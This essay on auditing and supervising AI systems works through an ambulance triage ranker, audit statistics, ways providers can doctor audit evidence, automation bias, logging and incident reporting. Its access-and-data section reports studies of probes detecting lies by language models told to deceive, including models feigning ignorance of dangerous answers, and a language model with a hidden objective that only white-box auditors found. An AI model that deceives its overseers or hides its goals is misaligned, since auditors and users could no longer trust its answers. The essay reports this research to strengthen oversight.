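Much of this list concerns people and their decisions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from accounting between an audit, which checks outcomes, and assurance, which also checks the process behind them. They wrote interview questions for everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities a system affects, a rubric of good practice and a template for the report. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance,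 and interviewed six experts about the method. They report early signs that it works, but do not try to show that a good process causes good outcomes. The ranker's auditor can learn from interviews where to look, but even a careful team can build a ranker that misses patients.

### Drawing the sample

Suppose the ranker misses 10% of the seriously ill patients whose callers speak the language well and 15% of those whose callers do not. The auditor does not know this and has to choose a sample large enough to detect the difference. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists (the significance level). She also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power).

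The gap that she observes will vary by chance from one sample to the next. With $n$ cases in each group and true error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, its standard error is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A test at the 5% level counts a gap as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80. Setting the true gap of 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives:

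$$n=\frac{2.80^2\,(0.10\times0.90+0.15\times0.85)}{0.05^2}\approx 682$$

She therefore needs about 680 seriously ill patients in each group. If the service takes 500 calls a day, 2% of callers speak little of the language, and one patient in twenty is seriously ill, then the smaller group provides one such patient every other day. Collecting 680 would take nearly four years.

She can shorten this by using thousands of cases from the larger group, which are plentiful, so that about 400 from the smaller group will do. She could also pool records from several ambulance services that use the same version of the model. She should sample each group separately, because only one in fifty calls in a random sample of all calls would come from the smaller group.

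Detecting a difference half as large, 10% against 12.5%, raises the number of cases needed to about 2,500 per group. If she compares five language groups with the majority and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to as much as about 23%. Testing each at 1% reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of cases needed to detect the original difference to roughly 1,000 per group.

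Groups can fare differently even when a test finds "no significant difference" between them. With 680 cases in each group, the test would detect a true gap of two percentage points only about one time in five.

### Access, data or computing power

Deeper access might make up for a small sample. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can substitute access, data and computing power for one another. Their auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network trained for the task. They varied the size of the probe, the number of queries and how much of the audited model the probe could see, and ran each combination 64 times. A neural network calculates in layers, and the researchers opened these to the probe one after another, from the output back towards the input.

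In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which marked the group. They rewarded unequal treatment in some models and penalised it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group. More queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points), unless the probe was very small. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues point out that the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which black-box access already supplies.

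The pattern was different for manipulation, where a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to another case. Using 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers replaced honest responses with the model's responses to similar cases that it had put in the opposite class with about the same confidence. They scored each probe by how often it would rate a switched response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

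A probe that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or number of queries. Adding the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average was only about 0.69, although it includes probes with very little data. Careless cheating was much easier to catch. When the researchers swapped in the nearest case of the opposite class without matching the confidence, probes detected it almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

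The last task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers used four open models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had judged about 450 statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive that were hidden from the probe.

| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting switched responses | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
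| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries | 1 to 1,400 queries | 100 to 3,000 replies |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Score rises by about 0.19 in all | First internal layer adds 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more data | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
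| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little, except for the smallest probes | Adds 0.035 at most |

The lie detectors scored 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 replies and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 replies and that layer. The value of access varied between models, so a rule on access that suits one model may not suit another. From the text alone, detectors scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's.

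These high scores fell when the detectors were tested on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind they had been trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra training data often slightly lowered scores on new kinds of lie, probably because the detectors learned peculiarities of the old ones. An auditor who buys a lie detector with a high score should therefore ask what kinds of lie its developers tested it on.

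The figures do not transfer directly to a public service. The small classifiers had five inputs and invented data, while the Swedish dispatch model has thousands of inputs from real calls. The fairness probe needed at most 50 cases per group because it had also learned from more than a thousand other models whose true gaps the researchers knew. The ranker's auditor has only one model, so she still needs her 680. She also needs to know which patients were seriously ill, whereas a gap in average predictions can be measured without any outcomes. Goyal and colleagues say their three tasks do not represent all audits.

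The difference between the tasks is still useful when a service negotiates a contract. An auditor who wants to learn whether a ranker treats groups differently should first ask for records with languages and outcomes, but she needs access to the model's internals to learn whether the provider's answers are genuine. The AI Act lets a notified body see the parameters only as a last resort. That works for checking how groups are treated, but it is a weak safeguard against a dishonest provider, whose answers can pass every other check.

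### The dispute over black-box audits

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the outputs alone give her few hints about where the failures are. If a safeguard happens to hold during her tests, she may also wrongly conclude that the system itself is safe. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of the most capable models to test versions without the usual safeguards. In one exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite, researchers hid an objective in a language model. A team with access to the model's parameters and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

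But inside access doesn't always help much. It hardly improved the estimates in the fairness task, and in another study that Goyal and colleagues cite, white-box detectors of deception were only slightly better than black-box ones. The argument for inside access is convincing for claims about hidden behaviour and honest answers, but much less so for error rates, provided the auditor can be sure she is testing the system patients get.

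Providers object to deeper access on grounds of trade secrets, privacy and security. These worries have some basis even for black-box access, since Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used queries to reconstruct features of a model, extract its training data and train copies. Brundage and colleagues answer with arrangements that other industries already use, and with some newer technology:

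- *Trade secrets.* Auditors can work on the provider's premises or on monitored computers, under agreements that make them liable for leaks. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict. A provider can also divide the material so that no single auditor sees everything.
- *Privacy.* An auditor can run her tests in a closed environment and take away only totals. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip, can let an auditor's data and a provider's model meet without either side seeing the other's. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.
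- *Security.* Nobody can recall stolen parameters, so the auditor can examine them in a place from which she cannot copy them.

The closed environment should also prevent the provider from watching the tests, because a provider who has seen them can prepare for the next audit.

The objections to outside access are weaker for an ambulance ranker than for a leading AI company's newest model. The Swedish team published its source code. The patients' records are sensitive, but the ambulance service already holds them, so privacy gives the provider little reason to refuse tests on new calls. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should, like financial auditors, draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

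Greater certainty costs more, however. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence and can detect negligence or cherry-picked test results, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the second. It describes the third level, which would catch most concealment, as very difficult today, and the highest as infeasible. A ranker is far smaller and simpler than those companies' systems, so catching deception in an audit of one should be more practical.

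### How a provider can doctor the evidence

Vadlamani and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspicious episodes in AI audits involving Meta. Scientists found inconsistencies in data that the company had given them, and critics later found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of it. Neither episode proves that Meta intended to deceive, but both show that an auditor can't assume she is seeing the system as it normally runs.

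*Fairwashing* means giving explanations or samples that make an unfair model look fair. One form exploits the way LIME and SHAP query a model with altered, often impossible records. A dishonest provider can build a system that recognises these records and sends them to a harmless model, while sending real patients' records to a biased one. The explanation then describes the harmless model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* that researchers have shown this works. The defence is to test on real records, as Rawal and colleagues do.

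A provider can also publish a simple stand-in for a complicated model. Many stand-ins may imitate the model about equally well, and the provider can choose the one that looks fairest. An auditor can check whether the stand-in imitates the model less well for some groups than for others. Because every simplification has such gaps to some extent, finding one can raise suspicion but can't prove that the provider chose the stand-in to mislead.

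#### Chosen counterfactuals

One decision usually has many possible counterfactuals, and a provider can choose which to report. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it is not the best one under the ranking rule that the provider really applies. In one of their invented examples, a lender's model rejects a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The model would have accepted her if she were a man with an income of €28,000, which changes two facts. It would also have accepted her if she were 31 and had an income of €26,000 and a permanent job, which changes three.

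A lender who has promised to give the explanation with the fewest changes must report the one that reveals the role of gender. But a lender who sees the alternatives first could announce a different rule, such as the smallest total distance after rescaling each fact. Under that rule, the lender would report the other explanation, because its distance is slightly smaller (1.025 against 1.044). Both rules are defensible, and the explanation doesn't show that the lender chose the rule after seeing the alternatives.

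Hinns and colleagues used a standard census dataset and a program that searches for counterfactuals at random to test how much an auditor could detect with different amounts of information. The provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but suppressed those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full stated procedure found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In the first hundred, eight explanations were worse than the stated rule allowed, which exposed the provider.

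Detection became harder when the random seeds were unknown, because chance variation could hide the manipulation. In each of 100 pairs of runs, the researchers restricted one run to non-sensitive facts and left the other unrestricted. In 25 pairs, the restricted run produced explanations with fewer changes on average, so an auditor could not recognise it by poorer quality.

An auditor who has only the explanations is in the worst position. Hinns and colleagues prove that she cannot detect cherry-picking without limits on the possible models, methods and ranking rules. Finding one better alternative is enough to show that a provider cherry-picked, but ruling out cherry-picking would require examining every alternative. The researchers therefore recommend reproducible, standardised procedures rather than relying on detecting cherry-picking afterwards.

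An auditor with query access can run a simpler test without relying on the provider's counterfactuals. She can change the recorded language in every case in her sample and count how many ranks change. This test will not catch a model that infers language from short or garbled notes, so she still needs the error rates by group.

#### Biased samples

Sometimes a provider offers a set of decided cases as proof of fairness. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite work from 2020 showing that a provider can fool auditors by choosing the cases. Suppose the ranker missed 1,500 of 10,000 seriously ill patients in the smaller language group, or 15%. The provider releases 1,000 of these cases, which match the full 10,000 in ages and symptoms but include only 100 misses. The sample looks representative in every respect the auditor can check, but its miss rate is 10% instead of 15%.

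No statistical test on the released cases alone can reliably reveal whether the provider left some out. The auditor should draw the sample herself from a complete list, preferably one that the provider does not control. The ambulance service's telephone records would work, because they show how many calls came in each day, so she could tell if any were missing.

#### Answers altered for the audit

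A provider can also give the auditor different answers than it gives everyone else. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied this for audits that compare how often two groups receive a favourable decision. They assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the provider recognises all the auditor's queries and sees them together before answering. The provider then changes only as many answers as it needs to make the two groups' rates match.

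The auditor can catch this if she knows what good answers look like. Suppose she has 1,000 past cases, 500 from each language group, that doctors have marked as urgent or not. Before any changes, the ranker marks 40% of one group and 25% of the other as urgent, and its answers differ from the doctors' on 100 cases. To make the groups look equal, the provider has to change 75 answers in the second group. If 60 of these were right and 15 wrong, the number of differences rises from 100 to 145, which might reveal the changes. But if the provider picks borderline cases, where about half the ranker's answers were wrong anyway, the total barely changes.

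The paper proves two limits on this defence. If the provider knows what answers the auditor expects, it can always find a set of answers that looks both fair and plausible, so she must keep her reviewed cases secret and should not use a public dataset. If the answers she expects treat the two groups equally, she has no chance of detecting the manipulation, because each change that makes the provider's answers look fairer also brings them closer to hers.

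In experiments on employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases and based her tolerance for errors on the best accuracy they could reach themselves. When the task was to detect whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a provider could hide shrank to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three settings, some unfairness stayed hidden even with a large sample. Smiles are easy to classify, so an honest model makes few mistakes and extra ones are easy to notice. Ranking patients from hurried notes is much harder, so a dishonest provider could hide more unfairness.

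### Designing an audit that is hard to cheat

An ambulance service has an advantage over the researchers who study social media platforms. It uses the system itself and can keep its own log of every score. The auditor can build her tests around that log:

1. The provider hands over a copy of the model, or at least a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also states its explanation method, random seeds and ranking rule.
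2. The auditor then draws cases at random from the service's own call records.
3. She submits them in the ordinary format, mixed with reviewed cases that she has kept secret.
4. She compares the answers with the scores that the service logged when the patients called.
5. She reruns some of the cases on her copy of the model.

Comparison with the log is the best way to expose altered answers, because the provider gave the original scores before it knew which cases the auditor would choose. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also raise the problem that regulators currently have to warn platforms before an audit. The comparison helps here too, because a warning in September cannot change what the service logged in March. A mismatch does not prove fraud, since the provider may have retrained the model in between, but the provider then has to produce the earlier version.

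| Manipulation | Main defence | What may still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to artificial inputs | Test on real records, and inspect the code | A system that also recognises the auditor's real records |
| Chosen counterfactuals | Fix the method, seeds and ranking rule beforehand | Bias through inputs that stand in for a sensitive one |
| Biased sample | Draw cases from complete records that the provider does not control | Calls that nobody recorded |
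| Altered answers | Compare with logged live scores, and rerun a copy | False scores in a log that the provider keeps |

Cryptography may eventually make some of these steps unnecessary. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a provider can prove a statement about its model, such as that a certain version produced a certain answer, without revealing the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider such techniques more intrusive and technically restrictive, and say they have yet to be adopted. A proof that the model ran correctly would not show whether the input was a real patient's record. A log that the service controls costs less and is available now.

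### Reporting the limits

Suppose the audit covers 690 seriously ill patients whose callers spoke the language well and 410 whose callers did not. Version 3 missed 11% of the larger group and 13% of the smaller one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from two percentage points in favour of the smaller group to six points against it. A provider would like the auditor to report that the ranker treats both groups alike. She should instead report that she found no clear difference but could not rule out a gap of six points against the smaller group, and let the service decide whether it can accept that.

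The auditor should also state who drew the sample, how many cases she left out and why, which items the provider refused to supply, and which kinds of manipulation her access could not exclude. If she never saw the parameters or the live logs, she should tell readers that her finding concerns the answers the provider gave her.

Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions change. A finding about the ranker would expire when the provider retrains the model or the service starts asking callers new questions. Some things also need checking more often than others. An annual review may be enough for the provider's management, but each new version of the system needs a new audit, and software can monitor the live scores continuously.

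Vadlamani and colleagues likewise argue for treating an audit as continuous monitoring under uncertainty. The service could update the comparison between language groups every month as new outcomes arrive. But repeating an ordinary 5% test each month will eventually produce a false alarm, so before the first figures arrive, the auditor has to choose a method designed for repeated testing.

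## Supervising a system in daily use

Monthly monitoring can reveal that the ambulance ranker has become worse for one group of callers, but only after some of them have waited too long. During a shift, the dispatcher is the last person who can correct a wrong ranking. She has to notice that the ranking is doubtful, understand enough to choose a better order, make the change before the delay does harm, and record why.

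Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar control. The article does not require an explanation of each output or a recorded reason for overriding one.

If the ranking system stops working on a busy evening, leaving dispatchers with a blank screen would hardly be safe. The service needs a fallback, such as ordering patients by the call-taker's own priority and then by waiting time, and dispatchers need to practise using it.

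### When nobody has time to read

An overseer can read an explanation only in the time that her other tasks leave free:

$$t_{\text{read}}=t_{\text{harm}}-t_{\text{notice}}-t_{\text{decide}}-t_{\text{act}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time until harm becomes unavoidable, and the other terms are the times she needs to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Suppose a dispatcher has 90 seconds for a ranking and needs 40 to look through the patients' notes, 20 to decide and 10 to change the order. That leaves 20 seconds, enough to read about 80 words at an ordinary speed. If calls double and she has only 45 seconds, she has no time to read anything.

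Drivers have even less time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so if its software misses a cyclist 40 metres ahead, the driver has under three seconds and needs all of that time to look up and brake.

If $t_{\text{read}}$ is zero or negative, a person reading a screen can't be the safeguard. Designers then have to slow the process down, make the system act safely by itself or restrict its use. Explanations can still help in training beforehand and in investigations afterwards.

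### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even when people have enough time, an explanation may persuade them to accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice. An experiment can separate these effects only if some of the advice is wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 American clinicians on nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI advice, was 73.0%. Six cases came with a model's predictions, and in three of these the researchers had deliberately biased the model. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw explanations and 231 did not. The explanations highlighted the parts of the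 chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

| Change in accuracy from baseline | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did about two points better than those who did not. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study can't exclude a modest benefit. But the explanations clearly failed to undo the damage, even though they exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians could see this and still made worse diagnoses than they had made alone. The study used written cases,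 which leave out much of a real ward, including colleagues who might catch a mistake and interruptions that might cause one.

Other experiments found that explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's advice. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

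In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of two drugs for 16 patients. The AI's suggestions changed their prescriptions significantly, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase the effect.

A newer experiment shows how an overall score can hide the errors people miss. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured "appropriate reliance", which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. Explanations in ordinary language raised it overall, but the gain came from cases where the advice was correct, which 74.6% of people followed when given explanations and 69.9% followed without them. When the advice was wrong, 37.7% of people given explanations overrode it, compared with 40.0% of those without, a difference well within chance.

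Suppose such a system gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 900 are correct. At these rates, explanations would increase the number of times people make the appropriate choice from 669 to 709, but people would catch 38 of the 100 errors, compared with 40 without explanations.

Some studies can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but it used only cases in which the AI was right. A regulator who receives such a study from a provider can't learn from it how staff will handle the system's mistakes.

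Explanations can help with some tasks and designs. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI making errors was unreliable. People were also more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted, but a misleading picture and a misleading text together could doubly misdirect them. A provider should have to show that its own explanation helps its own users catch errors.

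Users' opinions are a poor substitute for that test. Among the intensive-care doctors, those who rated the explanations as more useful were not the ones whose prescriptions the explanations had changed. In an experiment that the imaging review describes, 118 people without medical expertise preferred counterfactuals to LIME and another method, and trusted them more. But trust is desirable only when the system is reliable. If a display makes dispatchers more confident in every ranking, right or wrong, their satisfaction will rise and they will miss more errors.

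### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to rely too much on an automated system's output. It can make a dispatcher accept a wrong ranking, or overlook a patient because the software has not flagged him. Besides laziness, it can result from how rarely the system makes a dangerous error. If one ranking in 200 is dangerous and a dispatcher handles 40 in a shift, she will meet a dangerous one about every five shifts. Nearly all her careful checks will confirm the system's ranking, so checking less will seem reasonable, and for most patients it will do no harm.

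Article 14 of the AI Act expects overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer, such as an ambulance service, decides how many calls each dispatcher handles and whether managers welcome overrides. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. But it doesn't limit their workload, so a dispatcher who knows about automation bias may still be too busy to resist it.

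### Other ways to reduce over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that tell people how reliable the system is, through explanations or signs of its certainty.

A certainty display is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that of 100 rankings marked as 80% certain, about 80 are correct. The dispatcher could then spend her few spare seconds on the least certain rankings. But those 80 correct rankings might be 75 out of 90 for fluent callers and 5 out of 10 for everyone else, so the service has to check calibration for each group. Even accurate percentages may not produce the best decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites research finding that uncalibrated models can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

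The software can also abstain, giving no ranking when its certainty is too low. Suppose it makes 25 errors in 500 calls a day, and ten of them are among the 50 calls with the lowest certainty. Abstaining on those 50 removes ten errors, but the dispatcher then has to rank those patients unaided. If she makes six errors, abstaining prevents only four. Abstentions may also be most common on the busiest evenings, because call-takers write their least detailed notes then.

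Limits on when a system may be used work without anyone having to spot a bad output. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a rule against using the biased model for patients over 80 would have blocked the fault that the highlighted X-rays did not prevent. Testers or auditors have to discover the fault first. The software should enforce the limit, because a dispatcher can forget it.

Adding a second reader can block more wrong advice, but it can also block more correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people without explanations overrode 40% of wrong advice and rejected 30.1% of correct advice. If two such people judged every case independently and either could block the advice, they would block 64% of the wrong advice ($1-0.6^2$) and 51% of the correct advice. A pair therefore needs a good way to settle disagreements. The benefit would be smaller if both had seen the same AI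 output first, since they would tend to make the same mistake. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide first, as clinicians did in the Norwegian cerebral palsy study. A dispatcher can't do this for every call, but in one call out of twenty she could name her first choice before seeing the model's ranking. This would keep her in practice and show the service how often she and the model disagree.

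Seniority does not seem to replace specific training. The study of intensive-care doctors found no correlation between their clinical experience and their AI-supported decisions. Training should therefore include examples of the system's known errors, and the service should test whether the training works by planting errors for staff to find. The test needs enough errors to measure how often staff catch them. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* used 16 cases, and the AI's list omitted the right diagnosis in eight of them. But staff who meet errors in half the cases will be more suspicious than they are at work, so the test will overstate how well they normally do. Because a dispatcher who overrides every ranking will catch every error, the service should also count the correct rankings that staff reject.

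### What a useful log contains

The log has to let someone who was not there reconstruct both the ranking and the dispatcher's response. An entry for the woman with stomach pain might look like this:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Call 4471, ranked at 19:42:10 | Puts events in order |
| Inputs | Notes and answers exactly as the model received them, with blanks marked | Allows a rerun, even if someone later edits the notes |
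| Model version | Digital fingerprint of the file, with its settings | Identifies the model to rerun |
| Output | Score 0.21, third of five, with the other four scores | Shows who went ahead of her |
| Warnings | "Question 7 not asked" | Shows whether the dispatcher had a reason to doubt the score |
| Explanation shown | "Normal breathing; cramps", with the method, baseline and random seed | Preserves what was on the screen |
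| Human action | Dispatcher 12 accepted the ranking at 19:43:25 | Separates her decision from the model's output |
| Reason | "Agreed, no sign of worsening" | Records her thinking before she knew the outcome |
| Outcome | Ambulance arrived at 20:32, hospital diagnosis added later | Lets an auditor count errors |

The log should store the explanation itself, because some methods give a different one when run again. Storing the explanation doesn't prove that the dispatcher read it.

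The reason field can increase automation bias if dispatchers must give a reason only when they override the software. Overriding then means typing a sentence when they have no time to type, instead of agreeing with one click. A short menu of reasons for both choices would be fairer, with room to add a note when the queue is quiet. Managers should also avoid punishing overrides that turn out badly, or dispatchers will learn to agree with the software.

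Article 12 of the AI Act is much less specific. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor them. It lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification: the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. What the ranker records will depend on the provider's design and the service's contract.

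Article 26 requires the deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for the woman, whose lasting damage could take longer to assess. If the logs are on the provider's servers, the service should require copies in the contract. Longer storage means keeping health data and a detailed record of each dispatcher's work, so the service should limit who can see them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

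### How incidents reach regulators in Europe

A log helps other services only if somebody reports what it shows. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. The deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions.

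Article 73 sets the provider's own duty, which, like the rest of these duties, will cover the ranker from December 2027. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

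The woman's case could count as serious harm under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which includes permanent impairment and a longer hospital stay. The guidance also covers indirect causes, such as when a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor misses an illness as a result. But somebody first has to suspect the ranking. A dispatcher who agreed with it may think the evening was just busy, so the log needs to record outcomes.

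The rules leave out several kinds of event:

- *Near misses.* If the dispatcher corrects a dangerous ranking in time, there is no harm to report.
- *Unexpected user errors.* The draft excludes incidents that result from them. A provider might try to describe a dispatcher's over-reliance in this way, but the error is hardly unexpected when Article 14 warns of it by name.
- *Small-scale breaches of rights.* The draft asks for reports only of significant interference on a large scale, so discrimination against a single caller would probably fall outside.
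- *Reversible disruption.* A traffic-control failure that engineers can repair does not count as a disruption of infrastructure, though any serious injury it causes would still count as harm to health.

Some incidents go to other authorities. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft, and for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own reporting rules. An authority that wanted to compare similar failures in hospitals, ambulances and vehicles would have to collect reports from several reporting systems.

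### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes. It narrowed this order in 2025, and its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) proposes keeping the current version for another three years. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA chose that window to allow for the time it takes to hand over control and for confusion about who is driving.

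| Event | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage only | Monthly, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something | No report |
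| Near miss | No report | No report |

The order therefore leaves out a driverless car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone, as Waymo's cars have done.

Supporters of narrower reporting want companies to spend less time on paperwork. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying the changes would let manufacturers "develop faster". But the paperwork looks modest. NHTSA estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies, or roughly 175 hours each, which is a little over a month's work for one person.

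NHTSA's better argument is that it should concentrate on severe collisions. After reading thousands of reports, it believes minor ones are less likely to provide information it can act on. A physical impact is also easier to define than a near miss, so companies have fewer judgements to make about what to report.

Wider reporting could reveal a fault before it injures anyone and could make the figures comparable. The order does not require reports of each fleet's mileage, so ten crashes might come from one million miles or from ten million. NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system that was never meant for such comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

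Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects to two other gaps. Companies may ask to keep the written account of a crash confidential, although it is often the most informative part of the report. Their duty to report also begins only when they receive notice of a crash, so a company that collects no crash data may hear of one late. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from social media two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Both crashes involved Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance. Ford collected data from its vehicles, but used it to evaluate the system.

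Consumer Reports proposes requiring any manufacturer that can monitor its vehicles to look for crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, which already includes media reports, complaints and unverified allegations. That definition prevents a company from ignoring information it receives, but a company can still gain an advantage by arranging to receive little. The proposal would remove this advantage at a reasonable cost, at least for vehicles that already send data to their makers.

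Full reports on every near miss could make the serious cases hard to find. Companies could instead submit monthly counts of a few well-defined events, such as emergency braking or passing a stopped school bus, along with the miles driven, and write full reports only when NHTSA asks. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could try this then.

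## Investigating an accident

School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is now investigating one such pass by a driverless car. The car hit nobody, so the incident fell outside NHTSA's reporting order. Much of the explanation so far depends on a one-word message from a remote worker.

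### The school bus in Austin

This sequence of events comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped to pick up pupils on an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. The worker replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

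Feature importances might show which parts of the camera image made the software unsure about the bus. But the software had already stopped the car and asked a sensible question. The car moved off only after a wrong answer, so the message record explains more than an analysis of the image would. To explain the answer itself, investigators need to know what the worker saw and how the work was organised:

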